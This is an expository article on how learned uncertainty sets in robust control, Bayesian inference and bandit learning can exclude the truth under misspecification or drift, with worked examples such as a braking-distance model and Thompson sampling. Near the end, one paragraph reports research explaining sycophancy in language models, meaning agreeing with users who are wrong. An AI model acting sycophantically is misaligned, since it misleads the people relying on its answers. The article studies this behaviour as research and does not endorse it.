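# When Learned Uncertainty Sets Exclude the Truth: Misspecification, Drift and Safeguards

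## Uncertainty sets and how they shrink with data

An uncertainty set contains the models, or the values of a model's unknown parameters, that a learning agent still treats as possible. The idea appears in control engineering, statistics and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), under names such as ambiguity set, confidence set and feasible parameter set. The agent begins with a broad set and drops models as it observes evidence against them. A smaller set lets the agent act less cautiously, which is safe as long as the set still contains the true model, a property statisticians call coverage.

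An uncertainty set gives an agent a measure of how wrong its single best estimate might be, which the estimate alone does not provide. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a set that is too large makes a controller needlessly conservative, while one too small to contain the true system can lead to unsafe behaviour.

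### Planning for the worst model or the best

Suppose a delivery robot can take a main road, with a known reward of 5, or a shortcut, with a reward somewhere between 2 and 9. A robust agent judges each option by the worst model in its set, so it compares 5 with 2 and takes the road. An optimistic agent judges by the best model, so it compares 5 with 9 and tries the shortcut. If later evidence correctly narrows the shortcut's range to 6–7, both agents take it, and the robust agent is right to switch because even its worst case is better than the road. But if the range narrows to 6–7 when the shortcut's true reward is 3, both agents wrongly take the shortcut, and the robust agent's caution doesn't protect it because its worst case of 6 is higher than the true reward.

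Real problems usually have many steps, and the standard model for them is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The ordinary theory requires exact transition probabilities, a restrictive demand that robust Markov decision processes drop, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain in their survey. The agent has a set 𝒫 of possible transition functions instead, and it looks for the policy π that achieves

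max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P),

where V(π, P) is the expected total reward of π when P is true. An optimistic agent replaces the "min" with a second "max". To keep the robust calculation tractable, researchers commonly assume that 𝒫 is rectangular, a condition that *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out: the set splits into separate pieces for each state, or for each pair of state and action. The worst case can then combine a bad model here with a different bad model there, even if no single real process would behave that way, so the assumption adds some caution of its own.

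There is a good argument for optimism when the agent can tolerate mistakes. It is easiest to see in a bandit, a Markov decision process with only one state. The agent repeatedly picks one of K actions and receives a noisy reward, and its regret is the reward it has lost compared with always picking the best action. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) analyses an agent that puts an interval of half-width c around each action's average reward and picks the action whose interval reaches highest. If every interval contains its action's true mean, the agent can pick an action whose true mean falls short of the best by Δ only while c is at least Δ/2, because that action's interval must reach at least as high as the best true mean. Each trial of the action narrows its interval, so the agent can make this mistake only about (16/Δ²)·log(2K/(Δδ))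 times, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. This bound does not follow without the assumption that every interval contains its true mean.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to processes with many states. Their algorithm, UCRL2, estimates rewards and transition probabilities from counts and keeps every decision process within a stated distance of the estimates. It finds the most rewarding process in this set, follows a near-optimal policy for it, and recomputes when the number of times it has tried some action in some state doubles. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the diameter, the expected travel time between the two states hardest to connect. Total regret thus grows roughly like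 √T, so the average regret per step goes to zero.

### Three ways to build the set

The simplest case has one unknown, the slope θ in the relation y = θz + w, where z is an input, y is the observed output and w is noise. In this example, the true slope is 2, but the agent initially knows only that θ lies between 0 and 3.

Set-membership identification assumes a hard limit on the noise and keeps exactly those parameters that explain every observation within it. For a linear system with next state x(t+1), and with current state and control input stacked in z(t), Li and colleagues write the set after T steps as

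Θ(T) = ⋂ { θ : x(t+1) − θz(t) ∈ W }, over t = 0, …, T − 1,

where W contains all the disturbances the agent believes possible. In the slope example, let the limit be |w| ≤ 0.5. An observation of y = 2.3 at z = 1 permits slopes from 1.8 to 2.8. A second, y = 3.7 at z = 2, permits 1.6 to 2.1, so the agent keeps 1.8 to 2.1. A third, y = 2.45 at z = 1, permits 1.95 to 2.95 and leaves 1.95 to 2.1. Had the third reading been exactly 2.0 it would have permitted 1.5 to 2.5 and removed nothing. The useful cuts come from observations whose noise happens to lie near the limit.

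How fast the set shrinks therefore depends on how often the noise comes close to its limit. Li and colleagues proved that the width falls about as fast as 1/T for common bounded distributions such as the uniform, provided the inputs keep exploring every direction. In their simulations of a Boeing 747's linearised flight dynamics, the sets were smaller than 90% least-squares confidence regions and shrank faster. The speed also depends on how tight the assumed noise limit is. If an agent assumes a limit of 0.6 when the noise never exceeds 0.5, and z = 1 throughout, its set will never become smaller than the interval from 1.9 to 2.1.

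Where the noise has no hard limit, the usual construction is a confidence ellipsoid around a least-squares estimate. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues define it as

C(t) = { θ : (θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ β }, with V = λI + Σ xxᵀ.

Here θ̂ is the estimate, x runs over the past inputs, λ is a small positive constant that keeps the calculation stable, and β sets the radius, which grows very slowly with the data. For the three observations above, with λ = 1, the estimate is 12.15/7, or about 1.74. At a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives a half-width of about 1.67. This is far wider than the interval from 1.95 to 2.1, because the ellipsoid does not use the hard limit and must also allow for λ pulling the estimate towards zero. The half-width falls to 0.46 when V reaches 100, and to 0.05 when V reaches 10,000. With several parameters, the ellipsoid narrows unevenly. If V is 100 in one direction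 and 4 in another, the ellipsoid is five times as long in the less explored direction.

A hundredfold increase in data shrinks the width of an uncertainty set roughly tenfold, a rate of 1/√n. This happens because independent errors partly cancel. The sum of n errors grows only like √n, so their average shrinks to about 1/√n. For a single bandit action with n trials in a run of t steps, a standard half-width is √(2·log(2t/δ)/n) when the noise has unit scale. In a run of 10,000 steps with δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.51 after 100 trials and 0.25 after 400.

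A Bayesian agent starts with a prior probability b(θ) for each candidate model. After taking action a and observing o, it updates to

b′(θ) = b(θ)·p(o | a, θ) / Σ b(θ′)·p(o | a, θ′),

where the sum runs over all the candidates. A credible set at level 1 − δ is a set whose members' updated probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ. Suppose there are three candidates, equally likely at first, and an observation that has probability 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under them. The updated probabilities are then also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A second identical observation makes them 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the smallest 95% credible set drops the third candidate. After five such observations only the first is left, with probability 0.97. With a finite list of distinguishable models the losers fade exponentially, much faster than 1/√n.

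The same method works when the unknowns are transition probabilities. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) uses the posterior distribution to find the smallest set around the mean transition probabilities, because smaller sets tend to give less conservative plans. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) acknowledges a practical limitation of its own algorithm, which builds a separate region for each state-action pair and must divide the permitted failure probability among them. For 95% confidence over a thousand pairs, each region needs 99.995% confidence, which makes the sets very wide. The paper also notes that shrinking a set improves the plan only while the set remains large enough for coverage.

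### Coverage and its two assumptions

All three constructions require the true process to be in the model class, the set of models the agent can consider. If it isn't, or if the assumed noise bound is wrong, the agent's model is misspecified. The constructions also require the process to stay fixed while the data are collected. A process that changes over time is nonstationary.

If every disturbance lies in W, the intersection is guaranteed to contain the true parameter, because that parameter satisfies every constraint. The noise need not be random or independent, but the limit must hold every time. If the noise in the third observation of the slope example were 0.55 instead of 0.45, the reading would be 2.55, which permits slopes from 2.05 to 3.05, and the agent would keep 2.05 to 2.1. The set would be narrower than before but would exclude the true slope of 2, and no later observation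 could restore it, since intersecting only removes values. A larger violation would have left the set empty, which the agent would at least notice. Estimating the limit from the data does not remove the danger. Li and colleagues show that the smallest limit compatible with the observations never exceeds the true one, so they add a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. The guarantee also requires θ to stay constant, because every constraint concerns the same θ. After a change, old and new constraints describe different systems, but the agent still intersects them.

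The ellipsoid's derivation makes both assumptions in one equation. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues assume that the expected output, given the past, is xᵀθ* at every step, so the true relation is in the linear model class and θ* does not change over time. They substitute this equation into the least-squares formula, which leaves only averaged noise and the bias from the regularization parameter λ as errors. If the true relation were curved or θ* drifted, there would be another error that the bound does not include. The ellipsoid's size would not reveal this error, because V depends only on which inputs the agent has tried, so for the same inputs the ellipsoid shrinks at the same rate whether the model fits well or badly.

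In the Bayesian update, a model missing from the list has prior probability zero, and no amount of data can change that. The probabilities of the listed models always add up to one, so evidence against all of them still raises the probability of whichever fits least badly. The update also assumes that θ is constant, because it multiplies the likelihoods of successive observations under the same θ.

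### An aircraft that prunes its list of threats

*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) combines a shrinking credible set with robust planning. An uncrewed aircraft moves between surveillance sites and takes sensor readings at each. Every site has an unknown threat that follows one of a finite list of "prototypes", such as continuous radar emission or passive monitoring. A prototype specifies what the aircraft is likely to observe, how likely the threat is to detect it, and how the state changes. The aircraft earns reward for gathering information and visiting neglected sites, and loses reward for movement, sensing and exposure.

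At the start every site's credible set contains the whole list, with equal probabilities. Each reading triggers the Bayesian update for that site, followed by a pruning rule with two thresholds. If the most probable remaining prototype reaches the locking threshold, the set shrinks to that prototype alone. Otherwise the aircraft removes every prototype whose probability has fallen below the pruning threshold, always keeping the most probable one. At regular intervals it recomputes its policy from the robust Bellman equation

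V(s) = max over a of min over θ in U of { r(s, a; θ) + γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a; θ)·V(s′) },

where U is the credible set for the site in question and γ, below 1, discounts later rewards. With fewer prototypes in U, the minimum covers fewer bad cases and the aircraft becomes bolder.

Choi and Li compared this adaptive planner with a static robust planner, which never prunes, and with a nominal planner, which always plans using the most probable prototype. The test below used 12 sites, three prototypes and four sensing modes, and the figures are means over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each.

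| Planner | Observation reward | Exposures | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive robust | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
| Nominal | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| Static robust | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |

The static planner always chose the safest all-round sensing mode and learned nothing from its readings, but it suffered more exposures than the adaptive planner, which could pick the mode suited to each threat after identifying it. The adaptive planner did most of its pruning in the first 500 steps. It also outperformed the static planner on larger networks and when the threat models were not Gaussian. These results support pruning when its assumptions hold, but the true threat was on the list and stayed the same in every experiment, so they don't show what happens when it is missing or changes.

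Choi and Li prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ(t), the policy's true expected value is no lower than the worst-case value used in planning. Here δ(t) is the probability that at least one site's credible set excludes that site's true prototype. If this happens, the planner still produces a worst-case value, but the policy's true expected value may be lower because the planner did not consider the true model.

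A second theorem bounds the gap between the robust and nominal plans by how much the remaining prototypes disagree. The gap vanishes when one prototype is left, even if it is the wrong one. To conclude that the aircraft ends up planning for the true threat, Choi and Li must also assume that the probability of each set shrinking to the true prototype tends to one. Their pruning rule does not guarantee this by itself. With a fixed locking threshold below 1 and overlapping sensor distributions, a run of misleading readings can lock a site onto the wrong prototype, and the rule never readmits a model it has removed. Choi and Li warn that the final policy can be biased if sets shrink to the wrong prototype with positive probability.

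## How a shrinking set comes to exclude the truth

A stricter locking threshold would make Choi and Li's aircraft less likely to settle on a wrong prototype, but no threshold helps if the true threat is missing from the list of prototypes.

Random noise averages out as observations accumulate, but a wrong assumption in the model pushes the estimate in the same direction every time. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes between variability due to limited data, which vanishes as data accumulate, and model bias, which persists until someone corrects the assumptions.

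The width of an uncertainty set usually measures only the noise. Suppose the half-width after n observations is c/√n, and the estimate settles at a distance b from the truth. The set will typically exclude the truth once c/√n falls below b, which happens when n exceeds (c/b)². Halving the bias only delays this until n is four times as large. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty estimation in machine learning, argues that existing estimators also leave out the error that arises when the truth is outside the model class and the bias of the fitting procedure.

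### A wrong formula for braking distance

Suppose a vehicle's braking distance is the square of its speed, in units that make both equal to 1 at top speed. The agent wrongly assumes distance = θ × speed. It estimates θ by least squares from test stops at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each measured distance has a random error with standard deviation 0.5. As the number of tests grows, the estimate approaches the average of speed × distance divided by the average of speed squared, which is (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75.

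At speed 1 the agent's predicted distance is θ, while the true distance is 1, so the bias b is 0.25. After n tests, the half-width of the 95% interval is about 1.70/√n. This falls below b after about 46 tests, and from then on the interval typically excludes the true distance.

| Tests | Typical 95% interval at speed 1 | Chance that the interval contains 1 | Robust planner's stop from top speed |
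|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.41 to 1.09 | about 70% | 0.09 to spare |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.92 | about 18% | 0.08 too late |
| 10,000 | 0.73 to 0.77 | practically zero | 0.23 too late |

The last column shows what happens when a robust planner approaches an obstacle at top speed and brakes at the largest distance in its interval. After 25 tests it typically stops in time, because the interval is still wide enough to make it brake early. After 10,000 tests it begins to brake 0.77 from the obstacle and hits it. At low speeds the same planner allows too much distance. At speed 0.2 it allows 0.15, nearly four times the true distance of 0.04, so a long record of slow stops would look safe.

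White, Bandy and Portone (2026), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, show the same pattern in a Bayesian posterior, the agent's updated probabilities over the parameters. They generated noisy data from a sine curve and fitted a straight line to 15, 50 and 250 points. With more points, the 95% intervals tightened around the best-fitting line instead of the curve.

### What the estimate converges to

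The value 0.75 in the braking example is a pseudo-true parameter, the parameter in a wrong model class that fits the data-generating process best. The usual measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(g ‖ p_θ) = E[ log g(x) − log p_θ(x) ],

where g is the true distribution of an observation x, p_θ is the distribution under parameter θ, and the average E is over data from g. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions match. The pseudo-true parameter θ* makes it as small as the model class allows. When the model assumes normal noise of fixed size, this is the same as minimising the average squared error, which is why least squares finds θ* in the braking example.

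The divergence also determines how fast a Bayesian agent becomes confident. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent's list contains only a 50% coin and an 80% coin. Their divergences from the truth are 0.020 and 0.105, so each toss adds an average of about 0.085 to the log odds in favour of the 50% coin. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, an agent that started with even odds gives odds of about 4,700 to 1 that the coin is fair.

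If the model is correct, the posterior closes in on the true value. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that if the model is wrong, under certain conditions the posterior still ends up within a limiting set, but this set may contain several points and the posterior need not settle on any one of them. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 40% and 60%. The two candidates fit equally well, so the log-odds between them follow a random walk. After 10,000 tosses the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which is enough for odds of e⁴⁰ to 1 in favour of one candidate. Later tosses can make the agent equally certain of the other.

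Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the concentration result to models with infinitely many parameters, so flexibility alone does not make a model safe. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that when the model is wrong, a 95% credible set need not contain even the best-fitting parameter θ* 95% of the time.

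In large samples the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance V⁻¹/n, where V is the curvature of the divergence at θ*. The estimate varies from sample to sample with covariance V⁻¹BV⁻¹/n, known as the sandwich formula, where B is the covariance of the log-likelihood's slope for one observation. The two covariances are equal if the model is correct, because B then equals V, but they can differ if the model is wrong. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the agent estimates a mean and assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is actually 2, the 95% credible interval is half as wide as it should be and contains the mean only about 67% of the time, however large n becomes. If the noise is smaller than the agent assumes, the interval is too wide.

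An agent can correct the interval's width with the sandwich formula, but it is still an interval for θ*. In the braking example, the correction widens the interval by about 3%, so after 10,000 tests it still runs from 0.73 to 0.77.

### When the truth moves

A change in the environment has a similar effect even if the model is correct at every moment. Suppose an agent estimates a mean by averaging all its observations, which have a noise standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for 900 steps and then jumps to 1. Just before the jump, the agent's 95% interval typically runs from −0.07 to 0.07, so it excludes the new value from the moment of the change. About 61 steps later, it excludes the old value as well. After 100 steps at the new mean, the overall average is about 0.1 and the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16.

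If the mean is the loss from some action, a robust planner now prepares for an average loss of 0.16 when the true average is 1. Waiting corrects this only slowly, because the interval keeps narrowing as the average moves towards 1. It typically takes about 210,000 steps after the jump for the interval to reach the new mean. Discounting old data would shorten this delay but widen the interval while the mean is stable.

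Gradual drift is worse in that the bias grows. If the mean rises by 0.001 at every step, the average of all observations lags behind the current value by half the total rise. The interval typically excludes the current mean after about 250 steps, when the mean has risen by only a quarter of the noise's standard deviation.

### Silent and detectable failures

An agent cannot tell from either the braking interval or the drifting one that the interval has excluded the truth. As with the confidence ellipsoids, the width doesn't reveal it, and an interval around an estimate cannot become empty because it always contains that estimate. The agent has to look for evidence in the residuals, the differences between its observations and its predictions. White and colleagues mention two signs: predictive intervals that miss too many observations, and residuals that tend to fall on one side of zero.

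Such signs can be faint. In the braking example, the average squared residual tends to 0.2625, which is 5% above the 0.25 that noise alone would produce. With 100 braking tests, the random variation in this average is about 14%. A statistical test for curvature is more sensitive, with an 80% chance of finding the fault after about 160 braking tests. But the agent would have to think of checking for curvature, and after that many braking tests its interval has probably already excluded the true stopping distance at top speed.

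Set-membership methods can fail more visibly, by leaving an empty set, but the set can give false reassurance on the way there. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, analyse this in linear economic models with more equations than unknowns. If the agent allows a total misfit of at most d, its set for a single parameter is

θ* ± σ·√(d² − J),

where J is the squared misfit that remains at the best-fitting parameter, and σ depends on how sharply the fit worsens away from it. The worse the model fits, the larger J becomes and the narrower the set.

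For example, suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, and the agent assumes that the squares of their errors add up to at most 1. If both read 5, the agent keeps values from 4.29 to 5.71. The range narrows as the readings get farther apart. Readings of 4.5 and 5.5 leave values from 4.5 to 5.5, and readings of 4.3 and 5.7 leave only 4.9 to 5.1. With readings of 4.2 and 5.8, the set is empty. An agent that measured its uncertainty by the width of this range would be most confident just before the data refuted its assumptions.

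Two instruments can agree and both be wrong. If the true value is 5 and both read 7, the agent keeps 6.29 to 7.71 and detects no misfit. Andrews and colleagues split misspecification into a detectable part, which makes the equations disagree with one another but does not bias the best fit, and an undetectable part, which biases the best fit but does not affect the disagreement. The data therefore put a lower limit on the total misspecification but no upper limit.

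### Whether the best-fitting wrong model is good enough

All models simplify, and an agent may reasonably be content with the best simplification available. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of Bayesian remedies, gives this view a formal basis. The ordinary posterior is the distribution that minimises the expected negative log-likelihood plus the divergence from the prior. This description does not require the model to be true, but it does require that the log-likelihood adequately measure what the agent wants from a model.

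Whether the braking model meets this standard depends on its use. Over the whole range of speeds, the fitted line's average squared error is 0.0125, against a noise variance of 0.25, so it would be accurate enough for a rough forecast of typical stopping distances. For an emergency stop at top speed, its prediction is a quarter short. Least squares gives no extra weight to the speeds at which an error does the most harm.

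The best fit also depends on where the data came from. Had the test speeds ranged only from 0 to 0.5, the estimate would have tended to 0.375 instead of 0.75, and the agent would have been even further from the truth at top speed. This dependence matters more when the agent chooses its own data. Jewson also points out that the fit is sensitive to outliers. The penalty −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few observations to which the model assigns almost no probability can move the pseudo-true parameter a long way. More data generally cannot correct a wrong model, although it does reduce the influence of a poor prior.

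Andrews and colleagues test the defence by asking which prior beliefs would justify acting as if the pseudo-true value were the truth. To remove sampling noise, they assume the decision-maker knows the distribution of the data exactly. Some priors do justify acting this way, but they treat the misspecification as almost certainly negligible. They must also have thin tails, so that even after the data reveal a large misfit, the decision-maker still believes the total misfit is hardly larger than the part already visible. If the decision-maker gives any fixed weight, however small, to a prior that allows misspecification of every size, the justification fails whenever J is above zero. I think this is the most damaging result for the defence, because few agents could defend such certainty about a model that the data have already contradicted.

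Their own proposal is an interval that widens as the misfit grows:

θ* ± t·σ·√(J/(k − p)),

where k is the number of equations, p is the number of unknowns and t is the usual critical value from Student's t distribution. For the two instruments, readings of 4.5 and 5.5 give 5 ± 6.4, and readings of 4.3 and 5.7 give 5 ± 8.9. These intervals are very wide because two readings allow only one comparison. The method assumes that misspecification is equally likely in every direction, so that the visible part indicates the likely size of the hidden part. A fault that both instruments share violates this assumption, and if their readings agree exactly the interval has no width at all.

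A robust planner might instead enlarge its set until it is sure to contain the truth. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025) show in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* that this can force the planner to guard against wrong distributions as well. In one of their examples, outliers make up a fifth of the data and pull the fitted model away from the true distribution. The average divergence from the fitted models is 0.42 for the truth and only 0.17 for a wrong distribution whose mean is too high. Any set large enough to include the truth on this measure therefore also includes the wrong distribution, while a smaller set gives an over-optimistic plan. Dellaporta and colleagues reduce the problem by using an estimate and a distance measure that are less sensitive to outliers, so that the truth is closer to the fitted models than the wrong distribution is.

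### Tempering the likelihood

Another remedy makes the agent learn more slowly. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · p(data | θ)^w.

With w = 0.25, four observations count as one, so in large samples the interval is twice as wide. In the braking example, the interval then typically excludes the true distance after about 184 tests instead of about 46. The width still falls like 1/√n and the centre stays at 0.75, so a fixed power delays the exclusion but does not prevent it. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves that in moderate to large samples, tempering has no meaningful effect on the posterior's predictions.

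Choosing w is also difficult. Jewson describes several methods, some of which aim to match the sandwich formula, but a single number generally cannot correct the widths for all parameters at once. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, provide large-sample guarantees for powers that depend on the data, but say that how to choose the power in practice remains an open question.

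The interval stops shrinking if the power falls as data accumulate. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive such a rule by conditioning on the observed data being close to data from the model, rather than identical to them. Their approximation uses the power 1/(1 + n/α), so n observations count as n/(1 + n/α), which never exceeds α. Their coin example uses α = 1,250 to tolerate recording errors that shift the share of heads by about 0.02. When 51% of the recorded flips were heads, the ordinary posterior probability of a fair coin eventually fell to zero, while the coarsened one stayed high. At 56% heads, both probabilities eventually became low enough to reject fairness.

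The safety of this rule depends on α, so choosing α requires knowing roughly how wrong the model is. In the braking example, α = 46 would hold the interval at about 0.50 to 1.00, which just reaches the true distance. With α = 1,000, the interval would settle at 0.70 to 0.80 and exclude the true distance. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that if the misspecification is smaller than expected, α is set too low and the posterior stays too spread out.

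*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets the data determine how much uncertainty remains. An ordinary posterior scores each parameter's predictions separately, so with enough data it puts all its weight on the single best parameter. The new method averages the predictions first and scores the average, so it keeps several parameters if together they predict better than any one alone. In one experiment, the model assumed a fixed coefficient, but the true coefficient was randomly +2 or −2 for each observation. The new posterior recovered both values, which an ordinary posterior could not do.

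If the model is correct, the new posterior still concentrates on the truth. If it is wrong, McLatchie and colleagues guarantee calibrated predictions only when some weighted average of the models reproduces the true distribution. The braking model does not meet this condition, because any average of straight lines through the origin is another such line, and the true relation is a curve.

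## When the agent's own choices protect a wrong model

The braking tests covered every speed evenly, regardless of what the agent had concluded from earlier tests. An agent that acts on its estimates rarely gets data like this, because its estimates determine its actions, which in turn affect what it observes next. It may therefore never collect the observations that would correct a mistake.

An agent is more likely to keep underestimating an option than to keep overestimating it. When the delivery robot wrongly expects a reward of 6–7 from the shortcut, it takes the shortcut and soon has evidence against its range. But if the range has wrongly narrowed to 2–4 when the true reward is 8, the main road's reward of 5 is higher than anything the robot expects from the shortcut. Robust and optimistic agents then both stay on the road and learn nothing more about the shortcut. Robust planning makes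 this outcome more common, since a robust agent avoids the shortcut if any reward in its range is below 5.

### Equilibrium with a wrong model

When the agent chooses its own data, the best-fitting parameter in a wrong model class depends on the agent's actions, which depend on its beliefs about that parameter. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the possible steady states of this loop. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit the data its actions produce as well as its model class allows.

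More exactly, let σ(x) be the probability with which the agent takes action x. Then σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that gives weight only to parameters θ that minimise

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x)·D(Q(· | x) ‖ Q_θ(· | x)).

The sum is over actions, Q(· | x) is the true distribution of outcomes after action x, Q_θ(· | x) is the distribution that θ predicts, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An action that the agent never takes has no weight in this sum, so the equilibrium belief can be badly wrong about it. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian agents converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

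An agent can also stay wrong about actions it keeps trying. In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 at a price of 2 and 2 at a price of 10, so the low price earns 68 and the high price earns 20. The monopolist assumes that sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line through both true points has a = 42 and b = 4, which are outside both ranges.

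If the monopolist always charged 2, the best fit would be a = 40 and b = 3. That line predicts revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so the monopolist would want to switch to 10. If it always charged 10, every best-fitting line would predict revenue above 50 at a price of 2, and it would want to switch to 2. In the only equilibrium, it mixes the two prices, charging 2 in 35 periods out of 36, and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3. It then expects revenue of 66.7 at either price, but is wrong about sales at both.

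### Thompson sampling with two wrong models

Thompson sampling is a popular way to balance learning against reward in bandit problems. In each round the agent draws one model at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that model were true. If the model class contains the truth, regret typically grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes the case where the agent has two models and both may be wrong.

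If both models recommend the same action, the agent takes it in every round, rightly or wrongly. Otherwise, let model A recommend action 1 and model B recommend action 2. The outcome depends on how the data from each action shift the agent's beliefs. When rewards have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the log-odds of A change after action i by an average of

Δ(i) = ½·[(g(i) − B(i))² − (g(i) − A(i))²],

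where g(i) is the true mean reward and A(i) and B(i) are the two predictions. A positive Δ(i) means that A is closer to the truth for that action. There are three regimes:

- **Self-confirming**, when Δ(1) > 0 > Δ(2). Data from each action favour the model that recommends it, and the posterior settles on one of the two.
- **Uniform dominance**, when Δ(1) and Δ(2) have the same sign. One model fits better whatever the agent does, and the posterior settles on it.
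- **Self-defeating**, when Δ(1) < 0 < Δ(2). Data from each action favour the other model, and the posterior never settles.

Suppose A predicts mean rewards of (1, 0) for the two actions and B predicts (0, 1). Then Δ(1) = g(1) − 0.5 and Δ(2) = 0.5 − g(2), so the same pair of models can produce all three regimes.

| True mean rewards | Δ(1) | Δ(2) | Regime | Long-run regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
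| (0.6, 0.9) | +0.1 | −0.4 | Self-confirming | 0.3 if the agent settles on A, 0 if on B |
| (0.6, 0.3) | +0.1 | +0.2 | Uniform dominance | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | −0.1 | +0.2 | Self-defeating | 0.033 |

In the self-confirming case, luck in the early rounds decides which model the agent settles on. The tipping point is a probability of 80% for A, above which the agent's beliefs move towards A on average. A standard approximation, which treats the log-odds as a continuous random walk, gives an agent starting from even odds roughly a one-in-six chance of settling on A. If it does, it earns 0.6 per round from then on instead of 0.9. After 1,000 rounds of action 1, the log-odds of A have risen by about 100, so the agent practically never draws B again.

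Uniform dominance is harmless in the table because the winning model happens to recommend the better action, but a winning model can also recommend the worse one. If A predicts rewards of (1, 0.9) for actions 1 and 2, B predicts (0, 2) and the truth is (0.8, 1.0), A is closer for both actions, so the agent settles on action 1 and loses 0.2 per round relative to action 2.

In the self-defeating case, the agent takes action 1 two-thirds of the time in the long run, because the average movements cancel only at that frequency: ⅔ × (−0.1) + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0. It takes the worse action in the remaining rounds, so its total regret grows in proportion to time. Its beliefs swing widely. By the same approximation, the posterior gives one model or the other a probability above 99% about a third of the time. A pruning rule like the one on Choi and Li's aircraft would be dangerous here, because the probability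 of one model would eventually fall below any fixed threshold and the rule would permanently delete that model. If it deleted A, the agent would take the worse action in every round from then on.

Dai and colleagues apply their classification to a seller who has the wrong figure for customers' price sensitivity and is choosing between two models, one with higher overall demand than the other. The seller can end up charging one price permanently if they overestimate the sensitivity, but can keep switching prices forever if they underestimate it. In the second case, the seller sells less at the high price than either model predicts, which favours the model with lower demand, and more at the low price than either predicts, which favours the model with higher demand. An observer might blame the unstable prices on a changing market, although demand is constant.

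*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader version of Berk-Nash equilibrium, which also covers endless cycles, to explain misbehaviour in language models. It treats sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, as the behaviour of an agent whose model class cannot distinguish approval from accuracy. The theory predicts stable sycophancy under some reward schemes and cycling under others, and the paper reports matching patterns in six families of language models. The match is suggestive, but other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

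### Longer lists of models

With more than two models, Dai and colleagues track the log-odds of each model against a reference model. Each recommended action has a drift vector, which lists the average change in these log-odds when the agent takes that action. The overall drift is the average of these vectors, weighted by the current posterior. If no set of weights makes this average zero, some models must drop out. If such weights exist, all the models can stay in contention, but only if the drift tends to push the posterior back towards them.

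The surviving models form a smaller problem of the same kind, so a long list can shrink in stages, either to a single model or to a small group among which the posterior keeps moving. Dai and colleagues give sufficient but not necessary conditions for these outcomes, so some cases remain unclassified.

A balance point is less likely to exist when the list is longer. If the drifts are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that m models have a balance point is 2^(1−m), which is a half for two models and about 0.2% for ten. So a long list will usually shrink even if every model on it is wrong.

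### Tests on the agent's own data

The Bayesian update only compares A with B, and in the self-confirming example an agent that has settled on A can repeat this comparison forever without changing its mind. Testing A's predictions against the rewards would work better. A predicts an average reward of 1 from action 1, but the agent receives an average of 0.6, and a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting this gap after about 50 rounds.

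But suppose A had predicted (0.6, 0) instead. Its prediction for action 1 is then right, and it is wrong only about action 2, which the agent no longer takes. A test on the agent's own data can therefore pass indefinitely, however sensitive it is. Even giving the agent the true model as a rival would not help, because both models predict the same rewards for action 1.

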